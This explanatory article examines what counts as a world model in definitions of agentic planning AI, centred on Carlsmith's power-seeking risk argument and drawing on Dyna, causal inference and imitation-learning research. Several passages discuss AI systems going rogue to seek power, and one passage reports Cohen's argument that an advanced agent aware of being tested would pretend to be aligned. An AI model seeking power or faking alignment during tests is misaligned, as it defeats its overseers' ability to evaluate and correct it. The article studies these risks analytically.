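# The world-model requirement in definitions of agentic planning AI

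## What is a world model, and how does a planner use one?

A world model is a part of a system, or something available to it, that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, especially in response to the system's actions. In a chess program, the rules of chess serve as a world model because the program can use them to work out the position that would follow from a given move. The idea has roots in psychology and control engineering. In artificial intelligence, it distinguishes systems that predict an action's results before taking it from systems that act without making such predictions.

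The definition of a world model also matters in the debate about AI risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about existential risk from AI concerns systems that make and execute plans "on the basis of models of the world". The number of systems that fit this description depends heavily on what counts as a model.

### States, actions and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. An *action* is anything the system can do in that state. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. A chess move has only one possible next position, but a robot stepping onto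 ice could end up in any of several states, each with its own probability.

A *policy* is the rule that determines how the system behaves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from an agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a probability for each action. The definition includes history because an agent often cannot see the whole state (a camera does not show what is behind a door), and earlier observations help supply the missing information.

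The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. Value and transition function fit together in one relation, which underlies nearly everything that follows:

value(x) = max over actions a of E[ r + value(y) | x, a ]

Here x is the present state, r is the immediate reward, y is the next state, and E is the average over all possible next states. In other words, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. *Planning*, in this setting, is a search over predicted outcomes. The agent uses a transition function to work out where the candidate actions would lead, then picks the one with the best prospects.

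### A choice between two routes

Suppose an agent cares only about reaching a goal, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal from it. At the start, the agent can take action A, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. Or it can take action B, which reaches a halfway state with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. From the halfway state, action C reaches the goal with probability 0.8. The halfway state is therefore worth 0.8, and B is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is better than A's 0.5.

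Now suppose the probability that C works drops to 0.4. A planner that learns of the change updates its model and recalculates the value of B as 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which makes A the better choice. The planner switches to A immediately, without first having to fail with B.

By contrast, suppose an agent has learned purely by trial and error and has stored one number per action: 0.5 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.8 for C. The table doesn't record that B leads to the place where C is available. If someone overwrites the entry for C with 0.4, the entry for B stays at 0.72, and the agent keeps choosing B. The agent can correct that entry only by taking the route again, and the number of trips needed depends on how fast it learns. If each attempt moves a stored number a tenth of the way towards the value of the latest outcome, the entry for B will, on average, fall below 0.5 after about 22 further attempts.

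Researchers call the planner's way of choosing *model-based* and the habitual way *model-free*. The distinction is less sharp than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, a planner depends on the accuracy of its model. If the 0.8 for C goes uncorrected, the planner will also keep choosing B, even though its arithmetic is correct. Second, a system can use a model without consulting it at the moment of choice. Zhu describes both arrangements. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again. Alternatively, the agent uses the model to generate imagined experience, trains a policy on it, and then acts from the policy without planning. An agent of this second kind would have learned to prefer B from a model, but it would still choose B after C deteriorated, at least until it trained again.

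### Three things that share the name

People use "world model" to mean a state representation, a predictor of transitions, or a simulator. The example shows how much these differ.

A *state representation* is an internal encoding of how things are now. It lets the agent tell that it is at the start rather than the halfway point. An agent could hardly plan without one, but it contains neither the 0.9 nor the 0.8. Zhu likewise says that a *latent representation*, the compressed internal code that a neural network computes from its inputs, does not by itself specify how the environment evolves.

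A *predictor of transitions* supplies the missing numbers. It takes a state and an action and returns the likely next states. The action must be an input because, as Zhu points out, a predictor that ignores the current action averages over whatever behaviour its data contained, which limits its use for planning. If such a predictor learned from the records of someone who chose A half the time and B the other half, it would forecast success from the start with probability 0.61. That forecast would be accurate for those records but wouldn't help a planner choose between A and B.

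A *simulator* is something one can run forward. If one starts it at the beginning and feeds it B and then C, it outputs success or failure, and about 720 of a thousand such runs will succeed. It doesn't need to output a probability. A predictor of single steps becomes a simulator when its output is fed back in as the next input, but small errors accumulate. A predictor that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, gets a whole sequence of twenty steps right only about 36% of the time.

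Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, adopt the predictive sense because agents can use such a model to plan. They explicitly exclude the usage in which a representation of the state alone qualifies. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition function in which the estimated probability of each next state, given any state and action, is within some bound ε of the true probability. Predicting one step at a time is enough because they assume a *Markov* environment, where the next state depends only on the present state and action, so single steps can be chained into a forecast for any course of behaviour.

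In the example, if ε = 0.05, the agent's estimate for B cannot fall below 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, and its estimate for A cannot rise above 0.55, so it will choose B whatever its errors are within that bound. With ε = 0.1, the estimate for B may drop to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 while the estimate for A rises to 0.6, and the agent may choose the wrong option. A model in this sense is therefore a matter of degree. At ε = 1 any set of numbers between 0 and 1 would qualify, and how small ε must be to guarantee the right choice depends on how close the competing options are. Richens and colleagues offer a theorem for the separate claim that capable agents must contain a model of this kind.

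### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The predictive sense is also the oldest of the three. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism thinks by using a "small-scale model" in its head of external reality "and of its own possible actions." The model lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. In Craik's account, thought translates outside events into symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. An engineer follows the same steps to design a bridge, rather than building one haphazardly and testing it with a train.

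Craik did not think a model had to look like the thing it imitates. His favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It counts as a model because it combines oscillations in the way the tides do, and so has what he called a similar "relation-structure" to them. He added that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

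The psychologist Edward Tolman is usually cited next, for his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". In 1946 he and his colleagues had argued that a rat in a maze learns to expect food at a certain place, and not merely a chain of responses to stimuli. His place in this history is less secure than textbooks suggest, and may rest largely on later writers claiming him as a forerunner. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review of studies that used his "sunburst" maze, points out that textbooks omit the follow-up research, so readers take a disputed result as final. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article in the light of later psychology "badly distorts its meaning".

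Dyna, developed around 1990, turned the idea into a family of programs that could be run and measured. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Richard Sutton gave each program an explicit "world model" meant to mimic the one-step behaviour of the real world. The program alternated between real moves, from which it learned both a policy and the model, and hypothetical moves inside the model, from which it improved the policy further. Sutton tested it on a 6-by-9 maze with none, 10 or 100 hypothetical moves for every real one. With 100, the program generally had the best path by its fourth trip from start to goal, because planning had let it work out good moves over a large part of the maze by halfway through the second trip. Without planning, the program had by then learned only the last step before the goal.

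Sutton then tested a problem similar to the one with C by changing the maze while the programs were running. After 1,000 time steps, he blocked the short path and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the detour after about 800 more steps. A third received almost no further reward, although it also had a world model and used it just as often. This was probably because it chose its simulated moves using its existing policy, so it mostly simulated the blocked route, while the other two simulated random moves.

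In a companion test, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old path intact. Only the version with a built-in bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The others kept planning with a model that did not include it. Unlike the planner in the A and B example, these programs were not told that anything had changed. A program with a model could still recover slowly, depending on how it used the model and whether anything prompted it to check the model against the world.

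Dyna stored its knowledge in tables, with one entry for each square and move, which is unworkable for a system that sees through a camera. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the tables with neural networks. One network compresses each image into a short code. Another, with a memory of what came before, forecasts the next code, and a small controller chooses the actions. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber trained the compression network first, then the forecasting network, then the controller. They could also train the controller entirely inside the network's forecasts, which they called a "hallucinated dream", and then move it to the actual environment.

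The real environments were video games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the controller was the first to pass the conventional threshold for solving CarRacing, a driving game. It also reports that, on a task in VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom, a controller trained only in the dream worked in the real game without further training. The survey describes the paper as a homage to a design that Schmidhuber published in 1990, and says the toolkit was the new part.

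How the controller uses the model matters for Carlsmith's clause. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes the controller as a compact policy that takes the model's features as input. The controller therefore uses the model whenever it acts, but it does not generate alternative futures and compare them the way the planner did with A and B.

### What the clause leaves open

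The term "world model" has since been applied to much more than designs of this kind. Zhu's introduction, dated October 2026, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict future observations and actions together among the things it can refer to. Zhu notes that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Part of the reason for this ambiguity is mathematical, since the probability of an action together with its result equals the probability of the action (a policy) multiplied by the probability of the result given that action (a transition predictor). A single network trained on records of behaviour can therefore learn both, with no clear boundary between them.

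Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state *or* dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. It therefore includes a bare encoding of the present state, which Richens and colleagues rule out. The rules that a programmer writes into a chess engine do not qualify, because the engine did not learn them, even though they are a nearly ideal basis for planning.

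The phrase "on the basis of models of the world" therefore leaves four questions open. The first is whether the model must be a separate component, like Sutton's, or could also be knowledge spread through a network's weights or a program that the system calls when it needs a forecast. The second is whether the model must predict the effects of the system's own actions or may simply forecast what usually happens next. The third is whether the system must use the model at the moment of choice. The planner with two routes does, but other systems act from policies that a model helped to train, and it is not obvious that both make plans "on the basis of" a model. The fourth is how much of the world the model must cover. Sutton's programs planned with a model of their world, but that world had only 54 squares. An argument about existential risk presumably requires a model that covers much more,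 and anyone making the argument has to specify what the model must include.

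## What does Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning ask of the model?

The first of six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with cover the effects of gaining and keeping power. It engages in *agentic planning* if it makes plans and carries them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world".

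Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is close to plain agency. He stresses planning because people will say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but hardly anyone would say that it is planning to. He also wants the definition to pick out the kind of thinking to which arguments about power apply. According to those arguments, agents with very different objectives all have a reason to gain power, because it would help them achieve those objectives. A system can act on that reason only if something in it connects having power now with reaching its objective later.

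### A model that links actions to outcomes

Carlsmith's paradigm is a certain kind of human thought, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing so. He says we tend to think of this as having two parts:

- (a) The person uses a model of the world that represents causal relationships between actions and outcomes.
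- (b) The person uses it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, which may be complicated.

The planner that chose between two routes fits this description because its model was the set of probabilities for A, B and C, and it used them to select B.

Part (a) alone rules out some of what people call world models, such as bare state representations and predictors that ignore the current action.

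Part (b) refers to selecting "actions/outputs/policies", so a system may use its model to choose a whole policy and then follow it without consulting the model again at each step. It is less clear whether an agent meets this condition if its policy came from training inside a model, because the training procedure, rather than the agent, selected the policy.

The two parts also explain different aspects of behaviour. If someone drives to the wrong airport, we usually assume she was mistaken about where her flight leaves from, but if she drives to the right one and boards a flight to Chicago, we conclude that she wanted to go there. Carlsmith relies on this common-sense distinction between what an agent wants and what it believes about the world.

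### The "close enough" standard

People dispute whether human brains really do (a) and (b), and Carlsmith does not try to settle this. For his purposes, humans need only do something "close enough" to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, with (a) and (b) in mind. He applies the same standard to machines and does not require a specific algorithm or form of representation. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this "a very broad definition" and pointed out that a system can meet it without running a literal planning algorithm.

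Carlsmith nevertheless writes as though agentic planners actually use models to choose their plans. He says that any difference between using a model this way and behaving just as if one were doing so doesn't, by hypothesis, matter for prediction. The model therefore doesn't have to be a separate component like the one in Sutton's Dyna programs.

He also lists a number of things that he does not assume:

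- The system has an explicitly represented objective function.
- It helps to think of the system as maximising expected utility.
- The system plans in all circumstances.
- Observers can easily tell whether it is planning.
- Its objectives are simple, long-term or constant, or fit neatly into a set of intrinsic values.
- It is a single unit. Many interacting parts, none of which plans agentically, may together make up an agentic planner.
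- It can modify itself or go on learning after training.
- It has any particular range of actions open to it. A system that can only answer questions may count.
- Its plans concern the outside world. They may be about how to divide its own computing effort within a task.
- Its planning is open-ended. A system may plan only once someone gives it a task, or only to choose a single action.

Together, the points on this list make the definition of agentic planning easy to meet in most respects. The model must still link actions to outcomes, but the "world" it represents can be very small.

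### Which systems qualify

Carlsmith's examples show that the model need not be learned. He counts MuZero as planning, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game in order to choose its moves, but he also counts its predecessors AlphaZero and AlphaGo, for which programmers supplied the rules. Zhu's definition, by contrast, covers only learned representations. The examples also show that the model need not extend beyond the game. AlphaGo's models cover only the Go board, so Carlsmith holds that it lacks strategic awareness, but he still counts it as planning.

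Carlsmith thought various self-driving cars qualified too, based on his understanding of them in 2021. He thought they combined long-range route planning, based on a fairly limited model, with short-term predictions of how others on the road would behave, though he said he had not investigated this.

Carlsmith's definition excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random because they aren't doing anything close enough to planning, with a model, in pursuit of the outcomes they cause. Some definitions of agency would include a forest fire, since it reliably brings about one type of outcome across varied terrain. But a fire only spreads to whatever fuel is next to it, whereas a planner trying to burn as much as possible might leave a dry patch unburned today to reach a larger forest tomorrow.

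Some human behaviour also falls outside the definition. Pulling a hand off a hot stove looks more like a simple "if-then" in the nervous system than a plan. But Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on this contrast, because all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, and a system built from if-thens may still plan. He treats similarity to trip-planning as a spectrum with several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

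Carlsmith did not decide whether two AI systems met his definition. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft, carried out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he considered it an open question whether the program did anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its moves and acting in light of them. He could imagine a system like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, doing something like agentic planning as it generated text, but he thought the outputs people had seen did not necessarily settle whether it did. He said much the same about many animals.

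### Does the clause still exclude anything?

The words "on the basis of models of the world" may seem to add nothing to Carlsmith's definition if only correct predictions matter. Any system that reliably reaches its objectives looks, from outside, as if it knew what its actions would lead to.

The two routes show why the words matter. While C works well, the two-part picture predicts the behavior of the planner and the agent with a table of stored values equally well, since both choose B. Once both receive the news that C has deteriorated, the picture predicts a switch to A, but only the planner switches. The agents also differ when the objective changes. If someone asks both to reach the halfway state and stop there, the planner can use its model to find that B gets there with probability 0.9. The table has no value for that objective because it only recorded success at the old one.

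So the clause excludes systems whose behaviour doesn't respond to new information about consequences or doesn't carry over to new objectives, but it doesn't exclude any particular kind of machinery. For example, a delivery robot might work in a town with 20 bridges, any of which may be closed on a given day. A planner needs a map and a list of the day's closures. A table of ready-made responses could do equally well, but it would need 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, for each pair of starting point and destination, one for every combination of closures. Such a table would pass Carlsmith's test for that town, and he would presumably accept this, since the robot's deliveries would look the same as a planner's.

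A more serious difficulty is that we can reconcile almost any failure with the two-part picture by changing what we attribute to the system. A thermostat that keeps the heating on while all the windows are open could be described as planning perfectly well with a model in which windows never open. Richard Ngo, whose 2020 analysis Carlsmith considered probably the most similar to his own, had already raised a version of this problem. He argued that practically any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, so describing a system in those terms does little to help us predict what it will do next. He also objected that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal, to treat a system as an agent whenever this helps to predict it, works only if we already have some idea of the system's goals. We do for people and familiar artefacts, but perhaps not for an enormous neural network.

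The remedy is to specify the system's goal and its beliefs about the world before testing, then change one of the two and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The thermostat fails this test because it only compares one temperature with another, whatever information it is given about windows, fuel prices or tomorrow's weather.

Carlsmith doesn't specify which situations the predictions have to cover, and the range matters a great deal. A warehouse robot might learn by trial and error to charge its battery before long jobs. Within the warehouse routine, we can predict its behavior well by supposing that it foresees running out of power. But if the staff announce that they will lock the charging room at noon, a planner that understands the announcement will charge in the morning, while a robot with only the habit will arrive at one o'clock and find the door locked.

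Carlsmith's purpose suggests that "close enough" should mean close enough in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. He wants to know whether a system would seek power because power is useful, and the worrying cases are ones in which it has an opportunity that it never had in training. A good record in familiar situations is not enough to predict what it would do in those cases. This standard is stricter than anything Carlsmith wrote, but it fits his hesitation over AlphaStar, which had already shown plenty of skill at its own game. It is also harder to apply, because nobody can observe all the situations that matter. Carlsmith conceded something similar when he named muddiness about such abstractions as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead.

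### Having a model, planning with it, and acting on the plan

Carlsmith more firmly excludes systems that only generate the text of a plan. His example is a model like GPT-3 that writes a business plan in response to a prompt introducing an excellent one. Writing the plan does not qualify as agentic planning unless the system does it *in order to* select outputs that promote its objectives.

The text might describe sensible steps, such as finding premises, applying for a loan and hiring staff, but a pure text predictor writes "apply for a loan" because those words are likely to come next in such a document. A planner whose objective was the success of the business would choose its words based on what they would lead the reader to do. It might leave out a clever step that this reader would probably carry out badly, even if a typical business plan would include it.

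In a February 2025 essay, part of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith made this point a separate condition. The essay lists the conditions an AI system must meet before it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic ways that its developers did not intend. There, "agentic planning" means the *capability* to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. *Planning-driven behaviour* is the further condition that this process actually drives what the system does in the case at hand. The 2021 definition covered both, since it described systems that *make and execute* plans. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the same material, uses the clearer label "agentic planning capability".

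Three agents at the fork between A and B illustrate the difference. C has deteriorated to 0.4, and all three agents have the correct probabilities stored somewhere.

- Agent 1 can report that C now works only 40% of the time. It cannot combine this with anything else, and it takes B out of habit. It has a model but can't plan with it.
- Agent 2 can work out, when someone asks, that B is now worth 0.36 and that A is better. At the fork it still takes B, because its habits and not its calculations control its movements. It can plan, but its behaviour isn't planning-driven.
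- Agent 3 does the same calculation and takes A because of it.

Only Agent 3 makes and executes a plan based on its model, as the 2021 definition requires. Asking the agents questions would not be enough to distinguish Agent 2 from Agent 3. Carlsmith makes a similar point about language models. A model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. He notes that planning doesn't always drive human behaviour either.

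The essay adds two more conditions on agency. One is *execution coherence*, meaning that the system sticks to its plan for long enough to carry it out (Carlsmith compares the failure to someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't). The other is that the system's search includes a plan for going rogue. This second condition explicitly involves the system's world model, which has to be sophisticated enough for the system to recognise routes to power and see how power would help. Even then the search may miss the option, just as a person may know exactly how the payment system at work operates and never consider stealing from it.

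Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing AI agents already had planning capability, planning-driven behaviour and execution coherence, "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to judge whether their search over plans included rogue options. On this account, the successors of the systems he was unsure about in 2021 do plan, and the open question is now what their world models cover and which plans they use those models to consider.

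### How other definitions treat the model

Ngo's 2020 analysis breaks goal-directed agency into six abilities, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large-scale effects, coherence and flexibility. A world model isn't on the list, though planning and choosing by outcomes would be hard without one. Self-awareness here includes something Carlsmith's wording leaves implicit, that the system understands it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Ngo points out that an AI trained on abstract, third-person data might develop a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the AI itself and its outputs. Such a model could describe physics very well and still fail part (a), because it wouldn't link the system's own actions to outcomes.

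Ngo also wanted a definition based on how a system thinks, since he doubted that behaviour alone would reveal the goals of a system that pursues them imperfectly. He was more sceptical than Carlsmith about AlphaStar, which he thought was probably competent at its game without understanding what it had been designed to achieve or how its actions helped.

The clause disappears altogether in the work of Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They decline to define agency as something that a system either has or lacks, and name four characteristics that increase it:

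- *Underspecification*: the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: it affects the world without a human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it acts "as if" someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, "and/or" to make predictions over a long time horizon.

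Prediction appears only in the last of these, and the "and/or" makes it optional. A system could score highly on all four without anything that anyone would call a model. This suits their purpose, because they are concerned with many kinds of harm, including diffuse and delayed ones. A system that pursues a crude target with little supervision can cause such harms whether or not it foresees them. Carlsmith does need the world-model clause, because *power-seeking* as a means to an end is harder to explain without foresight.

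The two approaches also classify systems differently. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they operate strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. If such a robot used a model of its own arm to plan its movements, Carlsmith's definition would include it, since he requires no particular range of action. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts the four characteristics as the "agentic properties" that give rise to the new risks of AI agents, and it also doesn't mention a world model.

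*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is about "long-term planning agents". Its definition, as read out by Cohen's interviewer on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, covers any algorithm designed to draw up plans and to favour whichever one it "expects" to do more for a given goal in the long run. The word "expects" implies the same requirement as Carlsmith's clause, because a system can't expect one plan to turn out better than another unless it has some way of predicting where each would lead.

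In other respects the definition is narrower than Carlsmith's. It requires a long horizon, so a program that plans a single chess move would probably fall outside it. It also covers only algorithms *designed* to plan, whereas Carlsmith allows that planning could emerge in a model trained only to predict the next word. It is broader in one way, because it doesn't require the system to carry out its plans. A system designed to rank twenty-year strategies for a company's board would seem to qualify even if it never acted on any of them.

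These choices suit a rule that regulators would have to enforce. Cohen and colleagues propose that developers should be barred from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and in the Center for AI Policy interview Cohen says that legislators should write the definition into law. A regulator can find out what a developer designed and trained a system to do, but would find it much harder to establish that the system's behaviour is "close enough" to planning, especially in the cases that matter most. Cohen argues that an advanced agent that realised it was being tested would pretend to be aligned to pass. Carlsmith's two-part picture implies the same behaviour if the agent has a suitable objective and its model includes the test. But an examiner who saw only the test results could not tell that the agent was pretending.

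## Must the model predict the effects of the system's own interventions?

In Carlsmith's two-part picture, a planner's model represents causal relationships between the planner's actions and their outcomes. The example of the two routes showed that the model must take the action as an input, but that is not enough. Such a model can match past records perfectly and still lead the planner to the wrong choice when the people who produced those records were acting on something the planner cannot see.

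### Seeing a restart and ordering one

A company has a server that is failing 20% of the time. Its operators can tell when this is happening, and they restart the server in 90% of failing cases and 10% of healthy ones. An outage follows in 40% of failing cases with a restart and 80% without. When the server is healthy, an outage follows 5% of the time either way. In 1,000 typical cases, this gives:

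| State of server | Operators' action | Cases | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Restart | 180 | 72 |
| Failing | No restart | 20 | 16 |
| Healthy | Restart | 80 | 4 |
| Healthy | No restart | 720 | 36 |

Outages followed 76 of the 260 restarts (29%) and 52 of the 740 decisions not to restart (7%). If a planner cannot see whether the server is failing and treats these percentages as the effects of each choice, it will never restart. But never restarting leads to outages in 20% of cases, compared with 12% for always restarting and 12.8% under the operators. The company would have done better to keep the operators than to use this planner.

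The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happened. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone imposes x, whatever would normally have decided it. If z is the state of the server, the two are:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The second equation, the *adjustment formula*, differs from the first only in how it weights the states. Of the restarts in the logs, 69% were of failing servers, so the first equation gives 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.29. Imposing a restart doesn't change the probability that the server was already failing, so the second gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. Whether the server is failing is a *confounder*, because it influences both the action and the outcome.

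Experience would not necessarily correct the planner. Once it takes over, outages follow 20% of its decisions not to restart, instead of the 7% it predicted. But 20% is still lower than the 29% it predicts for restarting, so it continues to leave the server alone and never gets the data that would show restarting brings the rate down to 12%. Like Sutton's programs that missed the shortcut, it needs some reason to try restarting.

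Recording the failing state in the logs would not be enough to forecast the effect of a restart unless the planner also knew what causes what. Suppose that restarts wear out the hardware and *cause* the failing state. The table could be exactly the same, but 29% would now be the right forecast, because ordering a restart would also bring on the failing state. The adjustment formula gives the correct answer in the original example only because the failing state came before the decision.

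Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. *Association* covers what tends to go with what, *intervention* covers what would happen if someone did something, and *counterfactuals* cover what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. If 80 of every 100 failing servers go down without a restart and 40 go down with one, restarting might save 40 of the 80 and harm none, or it might save 60 and bring down the 20 that would have survived. The chance that a restart would have saved a particular server that went down without one is therefore between a half and three-quarters, and no amount of data on the effects of restarts will narrow that range. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves more generally that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not usually answer counterfactual questions. A planner can choose between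 future actions without those answers, so Carlsmith's clause seems to require the second level but not the third.

### Learned systems that made similar mistakes

Engineers can train a system to drive by having it copy recorded human drivers, a method called *imitation learning*. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a system whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake, because the light stays off until the system brakes. A system trained with the dashboard hidden learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

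To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in several standard control tasks and video games. The imitators copied held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but with the extra information they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or failed altogether. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted the expert better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cited earlier results from a driving simulator, where imitators given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than imitators without it, but drove little more than half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

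The imitator and the server planner both rely on a correlation that held only while somebody else was making the decisions, but their errors differ slightly. The imitator's error concerns what caused the expert's actions, while the planner's concerns the effects of its own actions.

The remedy in 2019 was to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by trying out the resulting policies or asking the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on the most common misleading input, the previous action, and addressed it without access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues needed neither a reward nor an expert to question. They worked out which inputs to hide by setting the system's starting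 state, and proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They tested it on simple control problems, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. Researchers can treat the problem, but these methods require either knowing which input is suspect or being able to intervene.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error closer to the planner's in *sequence models*, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a series. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that, in this record, the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it will pick one at random and predict a prize with certainty,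 although the chance is only 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator knows all these figures but not which machine is best. If it plays machine 3 and counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds go down by a factor of only 3, so they have still doubled overall. In the three sample runs printed, imitators that learned from their own choices settled on the wrong machine twice. Imitators that treated their choices as interventions, and so learned only from the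 payouts, were mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

A language model can make the same error when it continues a conversation, because it predicts each word from the words before it, whether a user wrote them or the model did. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that answers a customer's question with "cheeseburgers", accepts the customer's correction to tacos, and then answers "cheeseburgers" again when the customer repeats the question. Their remedy was to let the model act during training and have an expert show, at each point, what the expert would have done. This requires an expert to be available during training, and in 2021 they considered it an open problem to learn the same thing from stored demonstrations alone.

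### What adapting to change requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, however it was trained. The regularities that neural networks pick up in training therefore can't prevent the failures described above across all those changes unless they amount to a causal model.

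They describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect anything in the environment that matters to its utility. Classifying an image is like this, but driving a car is not.
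- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent performs well after any "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule (for instance by holding it constant or flipping it), and after any random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which change has taken place. Adapting to unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

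If the agent always finds the best policy, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility, in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but never its average. If the agent is slightly worse than the best policy, one can still recover an approximate model from its behaviour, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, though weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

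The proof relies on finding the exact mixture of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, a forecaster bets every day on whether the server will stay up. If she is told that it will be restarted today whatever its condition, it has an 88% chance of staying up, so she bets on "up". If the restart happens only with probability q, and someone pulls the plug otherwise, the chance of staying up is 0.88q. A good forecaster changes her bet when this falls below one half, at q = 0.568. An observer who sees only her bets can recover the 88% by calculating 0.5/0.568 = 0.88. If the mixture forbids restarts with probability q instead of forcing them, she switches at q = 0.625, which gives 0.8. The observer can then tell that restarting raises the chance of staying up by 8 percentage points. A forecaster who relied on the 29% from the logs would switch at about 0.71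 in the first case, and would bet wrongly on every mixture between 0.57 and 0.71.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why this extends to the rest of the graph. An agent that controls its utility despite disturbances must have learned how the utility's direct causes affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on upstream. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms to make good decisions.

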